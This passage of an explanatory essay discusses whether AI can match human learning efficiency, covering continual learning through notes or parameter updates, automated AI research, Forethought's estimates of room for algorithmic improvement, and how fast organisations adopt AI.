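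Many copies working together might make up for slow learning by each one. A commenter on Patel's essay suggests that a company could run tens of thousands of copies, pool their experience and train the model on all of it. Suppose a skill takes a person 1,000 hours of practice and AI needs 1,000 times as much, or a million hours. Twenty thousand copies could reach that total by practising for 50 hours each. The commenter recognises that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. It would also do little for the biologist, whose laboratory has a limited number of slides.

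### Learning that lasts

Researchers call a system's ability to keep improving as it works continual learning. In January 2026, Hassabis said that this problem "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, and named continual learning and better memory as candidates. In October, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) still listed both among the abilities AI lacked. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years therefore assumes that researchers will soon solve problems that were unsolved when he made it.

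One approach is to let a model keep notes, which is largely how Claude Opus 5.5 got better at Epoch AI's board game over ten plays. The improvement lasts as long as someone gives the model its notes. But ten plays of one game provide much less experience than a career. The notes also have to fit within the amount of text a model can read at once, and the model has to find the right note when it needs it.

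The other approach is to change the model's parameters as it works. Tandon and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained for this purpose can adjust its parameters while reading, with an effect similar to in-context learning. That doesn't yet show that it can accumulate all the skills a profession requires. New training can also erase old skills, as happened when Stern and colleagues trained models on grids and then on text.

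In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Patel compares this to in-context learning, which was impressive in GPT-3 and has kept improving. If continual learning improves in the same way, the learning gap will gradually stop protecting jobs, starting with those where a few pages of notes can cover what a worker needs to learn.

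### Whether AI research can close the gap

AI companies hope to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how models can learn from less data. Patel found this "super implausible" in December 2025, because people have worked on the problem for decades and the automated researchers would lack the basic learning ability of a child. He also argued that companies wouldn't bother teaching models to use Excel if they expected to have models that learn quickly soon.

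The argument from Excel is weak, because a company that expects a breakthrough in three years still needs customers until then. The commenter on Patel's essay also questions whether models need to learn like people to do research. If they can write nearly all the code, analyse results and suggest further experiments, they might do 5 to 15 years of ordinary research in one to three years.

Research on learning efficiency suits AI in one respect. In experiments such as Kim and colleagues', researchers train a small model on a fixed amount of text and measure its error, so a program can score each new idea automatically. Automated researchers could try thousands of variations without being fast learners themselves. But an idea that works on 200 million tokens may fail in a frontier model, and testing it there is slow and expensive. Researchers also lack a simple score for how well a model learns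 a job over six months.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. How far that progress could go depends on how much algorithms can improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses human learning to estimate the room for improvement. It puts a person's lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and projects that training GPT-6 will use 10²⁹ FLOP. If each operation is equally useful in both cases, algorithms could become at least 100,000 times as efficient.

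AI could also learn more efficiently than the brain, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to work with living cells. Forethought adds a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for better data and algorithms, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

The starting point now looks too high, at least for Anthropic, whose 2026 models mostly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Starting from 10²⁶ reduces the gap with the brain to a factor of 100 and the midpoint to 10⁹, which still leaves a lot of room for improvement. At the recent rate of about threefold progress a year, closing the factor-of-100 gap would take about four years, or about five months if research went ten times as fast.

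However, this estimate covers how much computation better algorithms could save, not how much data. A new algorithm could cut the computation needed for training a hundredfold and still need trillions of tokens. Many of the methods that do save data use more computation, so progress on one could even set back the other. We can therefore infer little from Forethought's figures about when AI will learn a laboratory's slides from a few corrections.

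Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

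Patel disagrees that organisations are the main reason for slow adoption, which he attributes mostly to what the models still can't do. He argues that skilled immigrants find work quickly, and that an AI that learned like a person would be even easier to take on because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. But a company that hires an immigrant already knows how to supervise an employee and who is responsible for mistakes. It would have to work these things out for an AI, even one that learned the job in a day.
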